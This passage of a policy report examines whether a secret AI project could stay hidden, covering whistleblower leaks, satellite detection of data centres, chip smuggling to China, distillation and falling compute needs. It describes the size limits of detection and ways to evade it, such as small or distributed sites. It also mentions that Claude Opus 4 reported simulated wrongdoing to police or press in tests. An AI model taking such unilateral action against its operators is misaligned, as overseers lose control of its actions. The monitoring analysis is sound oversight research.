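The law has improved since then, but unevenly. California's SB 53 forbids large AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, even if no law has been broken. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final text covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who happens to notice an undeclared model would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which applies only if they suspect a breach of the law. SB 53 protects reports to managers and the authorities, but not to journalists.

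The European Union's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI employees. In October, the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, was still campaigning for Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

Rewards could offset some of the risk, but existing ones fit AI poorly. The US securities regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and Scher puts the total payout since 2010 at more than $2 billion. An AI employee could claim such a reward if the company had deceived its investors. SB 53 offers no reward, and even 30% of its maximum fine of $1 million would be only $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo had at stake.

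A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it is to prove retaliation. In January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her objections had nothing to do with the decision. She denies the discrimination. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody in her position can prove why they lost their job.

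The second dispute concerned contact with outside investigators. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, says that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October. The company said that an investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI had told him it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at another firm, Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

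Outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right. A company has good reasons to control sensitive material, and it may have evidence that it can't publish. But other employees have to guess too, and the three researchers warned that the episode had already made colleagues less willing to speak freely. If fear of dismissal cut q from 0.5% to 0.25%, the chance that at least one of 200 people leaks within a year would fall from 63% to 39%.

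The month after the dismissals, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic still told Axios that their companies had internal models too dangerous to release. This suggests that q is far higher at these companies than 4 in a million. Suppose that two companies with 5,000 staff each produce one such disclosure a year between them. The rate would be 100 in a million if every employee knew the secret, and higher if only some did.

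Still, all these people were talking about well-known companies, and most raised general concerns without revealing a specific secret. No employee has yet exposed an AI project that outsiders had never heard of. Perhaps no such project has existed, or everyone involved has kept quiet.

### What if AI does the research?

A project that uses AI to do its research may need fewer people. That would weaken both claims about staffing, because the project would have fewer posts to fill and fewer people who might talk. At q = 0.5%, a two-year project with 200 people has an 86% chance of a leak. If AI lets 20 people finish the same work in one year, the chance drops to 9.5%.

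METR's finding that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic makes this more plausible, but the finding is about speed, not the number of people a project needs. The direct evidence on staffing so far points the other way. DeepSeek's pool of authors grew from 223 to 356 in a year, and the company is trying to double its staff. One would expect this from a company in a race, since a researcher who gets more done with AI is worth more to an employer. A secret project to build one particular system, with no customers to serve, might instead keep its team small. Thirty-one people are named on all seven DeepSeek papers, which hints at how small the core of such a team could be, although they relied on hundreds of colleagues.

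Automation would also let less skilled people attempt the work. For now this mostly helps those who already have the best models, because outsiders would first need an AI that can do frontier research. A frontier company could use its internal model to build the next one, with only a small team aware of the results.

AI systems that do research would be harder to find than human researchers. Scher notes that anyone can copy an AI system at almost no cost, and that smaller models can run on consumer hardware. An AI system also has no former colleagues who would notice its disappearance. But inspectors could monitor AI systems at declared sites far more closely than the law would let them monitor people, for instance by reading everything the systems write.

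An AI might report its own developer. In 2025 tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed the police or the press when it found serious wrongdoing in a simulated workplace. But the people running a secret project would decide how to train their models and whether to connect them to the internet, so outsiders could hardly count on such a report.

A project that replaces staff with AI leaves fewer witnesses, but it may need more hardware and electricity. A thousand AI systems doing research need no salaries or housing, but they run on chips that the project could otherwise use for training.

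## Can the computing hardware be obtained and run unnoticed?

Even a team small enough to keep a secret needs chips and somewhere to run them. A data centre the size of today's largest would be almost impossible to hide. But satellites might miss one a hundredth of that size, which could still train a strong model within a year. The chips are also hard to control, even though few companies make them. The United States has tried since 2022 to keep its best AI chips out of China, but smugglers have probably delivered several hundred thousand of them.

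### What makes a large site visible?

Large AI data centres are conspicuous mainly because of their heat. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips is about the size of a wardrobe and draws more than 100 kilowatts, roughly ten times as much as an ordinary rack of servers. Blowing air through the rack can't remove that much heat, so operators pipe liquid past the chips and release the heat outdoors through big chillers or cooling towers, which show up in satellite images. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, concludes that a project on this scale would be much harder to keep secret than the Manhattan Project.

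Construction attracts attention too. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 875 acres and will need about as much electricity as Seattle. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025. Like the operators at Oak Ridge, builders don't have to know what they are helping to make, but they all know the site exists.

A large site also leaves records. In the United States, it normally needs an air-quality permit for its backup diesel generators, and many local governments put the applications online. These can give the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, from the newsletter of the data company Cleanview, reports more than 500 planned American sites, even though developers often conceal their involvement for as long as possible. But somebody has to collect and compare the records. A writer at the policy newsletter Slow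 Boring tried and failed to find out whether the number of American projects had risen.

### How do analysts find the sites?

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, a search usually starts with a clue, such as a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. The analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, because a warehouse or factory is unlikely to have all three. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings because they had already studied an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data centre in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres too.

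The cooling equipment also indicates how much computing a site can do. Analysts count the fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and infer the power of the chips inside. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. The institute reckons that its estimates of computing power demand are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It has made larger mistakes, such as putting a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at an implausible 1.5 gigawatts because it had misidentified the type of cooling.

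In December 2026, Epoch AI's database of data centres covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment. The most powerful, Colossus 2 in Memphis, held about 1.1 million H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing power, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. About a year earlier, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had put the share at about 15%, from 13 American sites. A small organisation using mostly public sources had roughly tripled its coverage.

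Most of the missing half is probably not hidden on purpose. The institute concentrates on the largest sites and on those that opened in 2024 or later, and its coverage outside the United States is still limited. But it warns that the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power, and that some data centres are too obscure to appear in any of its sources.

Images also let outsiders check what a company says. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that the developer xAI obtained permits for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis in 2024. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. The turbines stood in the open, and the permit gave local people a number to compare with the photographs.

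The best time to watch a site is during construction, because a finished data centre changes little from the outside. But construction may not take long. xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, after hearing it would take two years. Images also cannot show who is renting the chips, and cloud companies often keep secret which AI developer uses a particular building.

### How small can a site be and still be found?

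Koopmanschap and Barten compare three enforcement tasks: supervising known sites, tracking new chips and finding undeclared sites. They expect the last to fail first as dangerous AI comes to need less hardware. Inspectors can cut the power to a known site as a last resort, and governments could track each new advanced chip because so few companies make them. But a smaller undeclared site gives fewer signs of its purpose and looks like a larger number of ordinary buildings.

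| Size of site | Power | What is visible from outside | Data centres of at least this size worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Chillers like those on many commercial buildings | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 10,000 to 30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, and it stands out because it has so much cooling for that size. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so an array of towers beside a small building looks odd. Electricity records alone are less informative, since smelters, chemical plants and other industrial customers also draw 10 megawatts around the clock.

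The main evidence for the 10-megawatt limit comes from a program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025, which judges from satellite images whether a building is a data centre. It recognised every test site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below. But four sites is a tiny sample, since a program that recognised half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The largest site it missed drew 3.2 megawatts, so the test can't show where between 3.2 and 10 megawatts the program starts to fail. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100e depends on this one open-source analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

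The limit could also be too optimistic, because recognising a data centre in a given image is easier than searching a whole region for one. If a program searched a million buildings, 500 of them data centres, and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, or 20 for every real data centre. In the Federation of American Scientists report, a trained imagery analyst considers satellite images poorly suited to finding even very large data centres from scratch, and describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. Together with Epoch AI's warning about sites below 100 megawatts, this suggests that today's public searches may miss sites well above 10 megawatts, particularly if nobody has mentioned them in print.

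All of this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. They stress that the range is very uncertain because researchers have barely studied deliberate concealment.

### What could a site of that size do?

A site with 10,000 H100e, running at the 40% of top speed assumed earlier, would take about ten months to perform 10²⁶ operations. Jared Kaplan says most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer. A site of this size, which is at the edge of what satellites can reliably recognise, could therefore train such a model in less than a year if its owner had methods as good as Anthropic's.

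That is a big condition, and the calculation covers only the training run. Developers also use a lot of computing power on experiments and failed attempts, many of which teach them the methods that make the final run efficient. Anthropic has far more than 10,000 chips for this work. One Amazon-owned site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Epoch AI lists under both companies' names, holds about 818,000 H100e. A secret project without that capacity would probably have to copy its methods from someone else.

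It would also be expensive. Epoch AI's cost model for the largest sites works out at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, or about $380 million for 10 megawatts. Many governments and technology companies could afford that, but few criminal gangs could.

Satellites reveal a site's cooling and power but not its computing capacity, so more efficient chips let a site do more computing without becoming easier to see. Colossus 2 has the capacity of nearly 1,200 H100 chips for each megawatt of computing equipment. At the same efficiency, a 10-megawatt site would have the capacity of almost 12,000.

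Developers can also spread a training run over many sites that are each too small to stand out. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes several countermeasures. MIRI's draft treaty already required owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and the revised version also sets a limit on memory. MIRI calculates that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of a secret network and force it to use five times as many sites. The network would then need tens of thousands of sites. Technicians would have to visit each one, and the treaty would reward any who reported the network. Governments would also collect most existing chips at the start, and could inspect sites at random or on suspicion.

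MIRI concludes that such a network would be very unlikely to stay secret. That is plausible under its treaty, though the technicians may not understand what they are maintaining. Without a treaty, nobody has to register anything. Even the treaty would depend on keeping count of the chips, because 16 H100s is about one six-hundredth of the size that satellites can reliably recognise.

### How many chips has nobody traced?

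Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's sales data to estimate how many chips could have unknown owners. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch had traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming all the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

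They treat the million untraced chips as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is very loose, since a million chips would fill ten sites of 100,000 each. The chips are probably scattered among thousands of ordinary buyers, but the sales data can't confirm this.

It is also easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located only 15% of the 20.2 million chips. That percentage seems to come from Epoch's announcement in late 2025, which measured computing power rather than the number of chips, and the newer figure of 46% has replaced it. Governments could locate more chips than a research institute because they could demand customer records. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the United States and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips,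 though that would still leave about 300,000 of the 20.2 million unfound.

### How many chips have smugglers taken to China?

Export controls test whether governments can keep track of AI chips. The United States banned sales of the most advanced ones to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Violating the ban can bring up to 20 years in prison. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and reporters at several large newspapers have investigated the trade. These conditions make scrutiny easier than it would be for most secret AI projects today.

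Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers took the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which they can generally do legally.

The institute made this estimate in two ways. The first starts with known cases in which chips allegedly left the legal supply chain, totaling about 282,000 H100e. The institute discounts this total because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling and gets a median of 530,000 H100e.

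The second method estimates sales inside China by multiplying the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024, and perhaps 20 to 200 in 2025) by the number of chips each one sold, estimated at about 200 to 12,000 a year for most of the period. After an allowance for chips that buyers imported without these sellers, the median estimate is 700,000. The institute averaged the results of the two methods, giving more weight to the first method because some of its cases come from indictments that specify quantities.

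The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that came to light, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%. Its report gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a footnote, without explaining the difference. Suppose investigators and reporters had uncovered 200,000 smuggled H100e. The true total would be 250,000 if they had detected 80% of it, about 333,000 at 60%, and 2 million at 10%. So the discrepancy affects the lower end of the estimate much more than the upper end.

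The 25% is an assumption, so it isn't evidence of how well scrutiny works. The institute based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). The corporate fraud rate matches the one-third that Dyck and colleagues estimated.

The second method does not use the detection rate, so it can serve as a rough check on that rate. If smugglers delivered 700,000 H100e, and 80% of the 282,000 in the known cases were genuine, about a third of the smuggled computing power was detected. But the method's 90% interval runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million, which would fit a detection rate anywhere from 10% to nearly 100%. The two methods also draw on some of the same newspaper reports. If they share errors, averaging them has made the final interval too narrow.

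Earlier estimates were lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist studied smuggling in 2024 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended their work to 2025. The table gives the medians in H100e, with 90% intervals in brackets, as Epoch AI reports them.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Total to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
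| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Both later estimates borrow from CNAS, so the broad agreement among the estimates adds only a little confidence. The recent figures are higher mostly because of evidence that more of the smuggled chips were powerful new models.

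### Did publicity stop the trade?

The smuggling was public knowledge by mid-2024. That July, the Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 sellers were advertising banned chips in China, and it spoke to 25 of them. In August, the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have them. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. Their combined computing power tripled because so many were newer models.

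Tighter American rules in 2025 increased demand for smuggled chips, so the trade might have grown even more without the publicity. But exposure posed little threat to the sellers, who advertised to attract customers. Selling these chips is legal in China, and American prosecutors could not easily reach the sellers.

The profits were large. In one case on the institute's list, chips that cost about $50 million sold for $103 million. By the earlier break-even condition, a smuggler who expects a 25% chance of being caught is deterred only if the punishment is worse than losing three times the gain, or about $160 million here. A long prison sentence might well be that bad for someone in the United States, but a seller whom no court will punish has very little to lose.

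The ban still had an effect. Smuggled chips could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which suggests that Chinese buyers could not buy as many as they wanted. The institute's percentages imply that China had about 2 million H100e, less than a tenth of the world's stock. Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought in a free market, but the ban may have kept out far more than the smugglers brought in. An export ban that works this well can slow a rival industry, but a ban on dangerous AI would need to work much better, since even one project that evaded it could be too many.

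### When did investigators catch the largest schemes?

Two alleged schemes account for almost 90% of the computing power in the known cases. The first involves Super Micro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and two other men. Prosecutors said servers worth $2.5 billion had gone to a company that was passing them on to China. AP's *3 Men Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle U.S. AI to China* (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly deceived auditors and became more brazen over time.

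One defendant, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges.

The alleged scheme ran through 2024 and 2025, so the charges came too late to stop most of it. Officials had noticed something long before the indictment, since the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary, but a large number of servers had allegedly left by then. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. At the scheme's average price, that is about 29,000 H100e. If one buyer had put them all in a single cluster, the cluster could have performed 10²⁶ operations in three and a half months, well before prosecutors announced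 the charges in March 2026.

The second alleged scheme involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia's records listed equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI counts the gap of 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100e, as possible smuggling. Its model includes the possibility that none of these chips went to China, because the evidence came from journalists rather than an indictment.

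On 8 December 2026, American law enforcement officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling, apparently for the first time. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) describes a new indictment in the Super Micro case, which alleges that the defendants sent servers to China for Megaspeed and its customers. The charges do not accuse Nvidia of taking part.

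The indictment strengthens the case against Megaspeed, but it may also mean that the estimate of total smuggling is too high. Epoch AI had treated the two schemes as separate. If they involved some of the same chips, its list counts those chips twice. Complete overlap would reduce the total in the known cases from 282,000 H100e to about 171,000. Nobody has yet shown how much the schemes overlap, if at all.

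A few days before the new charges, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that diversion was hard to control because it probably began with the company's "customer's customer's customer". This explanation is convenient for a company that profits from the first sale, but the problem is real, because sales records show a chip's original buyer and the chip may have changed hands several times since.

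Employees of companies bound by the ban may also help break it. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, over illegal exports of AI servers to China, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

Public records reveal much less than criminal investigations do. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers had ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. C4ADS also identified 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million, in trade data for 2023 to 2025. Together, these purchases and shipments come to about 0.6% of the value of the alleged Super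 Micro scheme. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem, but they show that banned chips were still reaching Chinese institutions more than three years after the controls began, and that some buyers recorded the purchases in official documents.

### How much does smuggling tell us about secret projects?

Buyers of smuggled chips in China did not need to keep their AI projects secret at home, because the rule they were defying was American and their own government had no wish to enforce it. Once the chips had arrived, the buyers could run them in an ordinary data centre, hire staff openly and buy electricity in the normal way. Many of the reported orders were also small. One seller told the New York Times that companies typically ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. None of the investigations describes a buyer assembling smuggled chips for a hidden frontier project.

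The ban was also a fairly weak form of control. Sellers had to check their customers, but no authority tracked each chip after its sale. Some treaty proposals would require such tracking, which might have made smugglers much less successful.

The evidence shows that a forbidden purchase of the necessary size is possible today. A site with 10,000 H100e would need only 1.5% of the computing power that smugglers are thought to have delivered. Epoch AI lists one alleged smuggling case involving roughly 10,000 H100s worth $250 million. A project in a country that enforced a ban would still have to hide its site, staff and electricity use. But if a project had its government's support, much as the trade in smuggled chips was tolerated by China's, foreign investigators might learn about the hardware only after the training run had finished.

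## How fast is the ability to train such systems spreading?

Monitoring hardware catches secret projects only while training a dangerous model takes a lot of chips. The number of chips needed for a given ability falls as methods improve, and those methods spread beyond the companies that invent them. Other developers can read published papers, download released models, hire people who worked on a model, train on its answers or steal it. The faster this happens, the sooner people with little to lose and no large data centre can build dangerous systems.

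### How far behind are open-weight models?

An ability spreads fastest when a developer publishes the weights of a model that has it. People who download the weights don't have to train anything, and the developer can't take them back.

Open-weight models usually trail proprietary ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each major open model's release a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score on an index of benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 175 days behind.

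Other measurements are mostly similar. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months from METR's data on how long a task models can complete. But *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Open models may do better on tests whose questions their developers can see, so the shorter figures probably understate the lag slightly.

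All these figures count from when a company releases a model, not from when it first has one. The AI Futures Project guessed that the public hears of a new ability three to nine months after it exists. Adding the two delays gives roughly five to nineteen months between the first internal model with an ability and the point when anyone can download an equally capable model for free.

A company's precautions cover only its own models. Within five months of Claude Fable 5's release, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has greater general ability by Raschka's index and lacks Anthropic's safeguards.

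### Papers, staff and theft

Developers need methods to build a better model, and although they can't learn these just by downloading an existing one, many have been published. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on better chips and performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure, but the company described the techniques behind it in papers that any competitor can read.

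Knowing that something works helps others reproduce it, even without a paper explaining how. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first.

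Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that papers leave out, though it is hard to measure how much. Some leave the leading companies and others join them. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, so the leading companies probably attract more skill than they lose.

Theft is rarer, or at least less often made public. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom the Justice Department indicted in 2024 for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. A thief who copied the weights of an internal model would not lag behind its developer at all, and would have a model that other outsiders can't download or query. It is therefore worrying that most of the companies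 in the 2025 study of White House commitments disclosed nothing about how they protect their weights.

### How much does distillation explain?

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so a developer that is behind needs only access to the stronger model. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, against the providers' terms of use and probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It called distillation the "core" of how these companies develop AI.

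China's foreign ministry told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited Chinese AI to "technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chinese officials had taken a softer line in private at talks in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters account carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. In the same report, an American official familiar with the talks said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people who know how Chinese developers work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

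There is little doubt that Chinese companies distil American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and several papers describe the practice openly. But the agencies infer the importance of distillation largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which don't measure its effect. Some of the agencies' details are also puzzling. The agencies say DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 using models that include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these two came out months after R1's release in early 2025 and could at most have shaped later updates.

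Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, has looked at the numbers company by company. Anthropic said in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calculates that DeepSeek's share, about 150,000 exchanges, would have had a negligible effect. Moonshot and MiniMax might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, enough to improve a model's later training noticeably. (One of Olmo 3's training sets had 20 billion.)

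Lambert also thinks distillation is losing importance. The best models now depend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, and another model's answers can't replace those attempts. The agencies say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Fable 5, but Lambert (2026), in *How distillation is used today*, had already argued that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect K3. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) also argues that distillation is not the main driver of Chinese progress, and predicts that losing access to American models would not hamper Chinese companies much.

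Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. It expects much larger savings for narrow skills. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with about one twenty-fifth as many active parameters, the smaller model scored 84% on a mathematics test, against 97% for R1. But on hard science questions it scored 34%, against 72% for R1.

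Someone who wants a single dangerous skill may therefore need much less hardware than someone who wants a broadly capable system. But skills that depend on a lot of scientific knowledge, as weapons work presumably does, may be among the hardest to fit into a small model.

### How fast does the hardware requirement fall?

Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability a given amount of training compute yields. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly it improves. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on a single scale of ability, C, and assumed that C depends on training compute F as

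C = k ln F + b.

Here k says how much extra compute helps, and b rises as methods improve. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same ability falls by a factor of

e^(Δb/k).

The average k was 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because the models within each generation differed in size but shared a training recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

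If training a dangerous ability takes 100,000 H100e today and the requirement falls sixfold a year, it would take 10,000 after 1.3 years. That is about the size at which a site can no longer be reliably identified in satellite images. At the same rate, a training run that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 5 × 10²³ in three years. The table repeats the calculation for slower rates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | From 100,000 to 10,000 H100e | From 100,000 to 1,000 H100e | A 10²⁶ run after three years |
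|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 5 × 10²³ |

Kaplan puts most 2026 Claude models below 10²⁶ training operations. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, then by the end of 2029 somebody using the best methods of the day could train an equally capable model with no more than about 5 × 10²³ operations. That would take 100 H100s, which fit in a small server room, about four and a half months.

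Costs fall faster than the number of chips needed, because a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. At the price per gigawatt used earlier, a site with 100,000 H100e costs roughly $3.8 billion. If the required spending falls by a factor of 7.8 a year (6 × 1.3), it would fall to about $8 million in three years, which a sect as rich as Aum Shinrikyo could have paid.

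These projections assume that the rate continues and that the builder trains for the same length of time, with methods as good as the leaders'. They also leave out experiments. The rate is very uncertain. Separate central estimates for the three Llama generations were four, five and twenty times a year, and Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 (no progress) to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an earlier study's estimate of two to six times a year.

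A different method gives a similar answer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed, fairly low score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell 50-fold in about two years, or roughly sevenfold a year.

The calculation also assumes a fixed level of ability, while the best models keep improving. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A hidden site that never adds a chip will eventually match today's best model, but it will fall further behind the newest ones. Its model could still be dangerous, since the existence of better models doesn't make it harmless.

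### Do the savings reach small projects?

Gains in training efficiency may spread slowly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the source of an estimated 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the published evidence on other techniques added less than another factor of ten.

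The missing gains seem to appear only in large models. In these experiments, the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was 8 times as efficient as its predecessor at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the Transformer and one other change that helps at large scale account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. So a rate estimated from frontier models probably overstates what a small project gains each year. But the extrapolation is long, because their largest model had 29 million parameters and frontier models have many thousands of times more.

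Some of what looks like steady progress in methods may come from growing budgets. If so, a limit on the size of training runs would also slow the efficiency gains that could make the limit obsolete.

Inventing a method can take much less computing power than exploiting it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, looked up the hardware behind 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s. The Transformer's inventors used eight much older chips, with less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. Inspectors would be unlikely to notice so little hardware, but it was enough to invent one of the most important AI methods of the past decade. The Transformer's full value appeared only when it was used at scale.

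Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported when they introduced each idea, so the count leaves out failed attempts, later tests at full size, and everything that closed companies invented but did not publish. The amount of hardware used to develop a typical innovation has also doubled each year, and on that trend would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. An individual would struggle to get that many chips, but satellites might still miss a site that holds them. Scher similarly argues that governments could not reliably find every cluster of eight chips, but that researchers become easier to detect when they test their ideas at scale.

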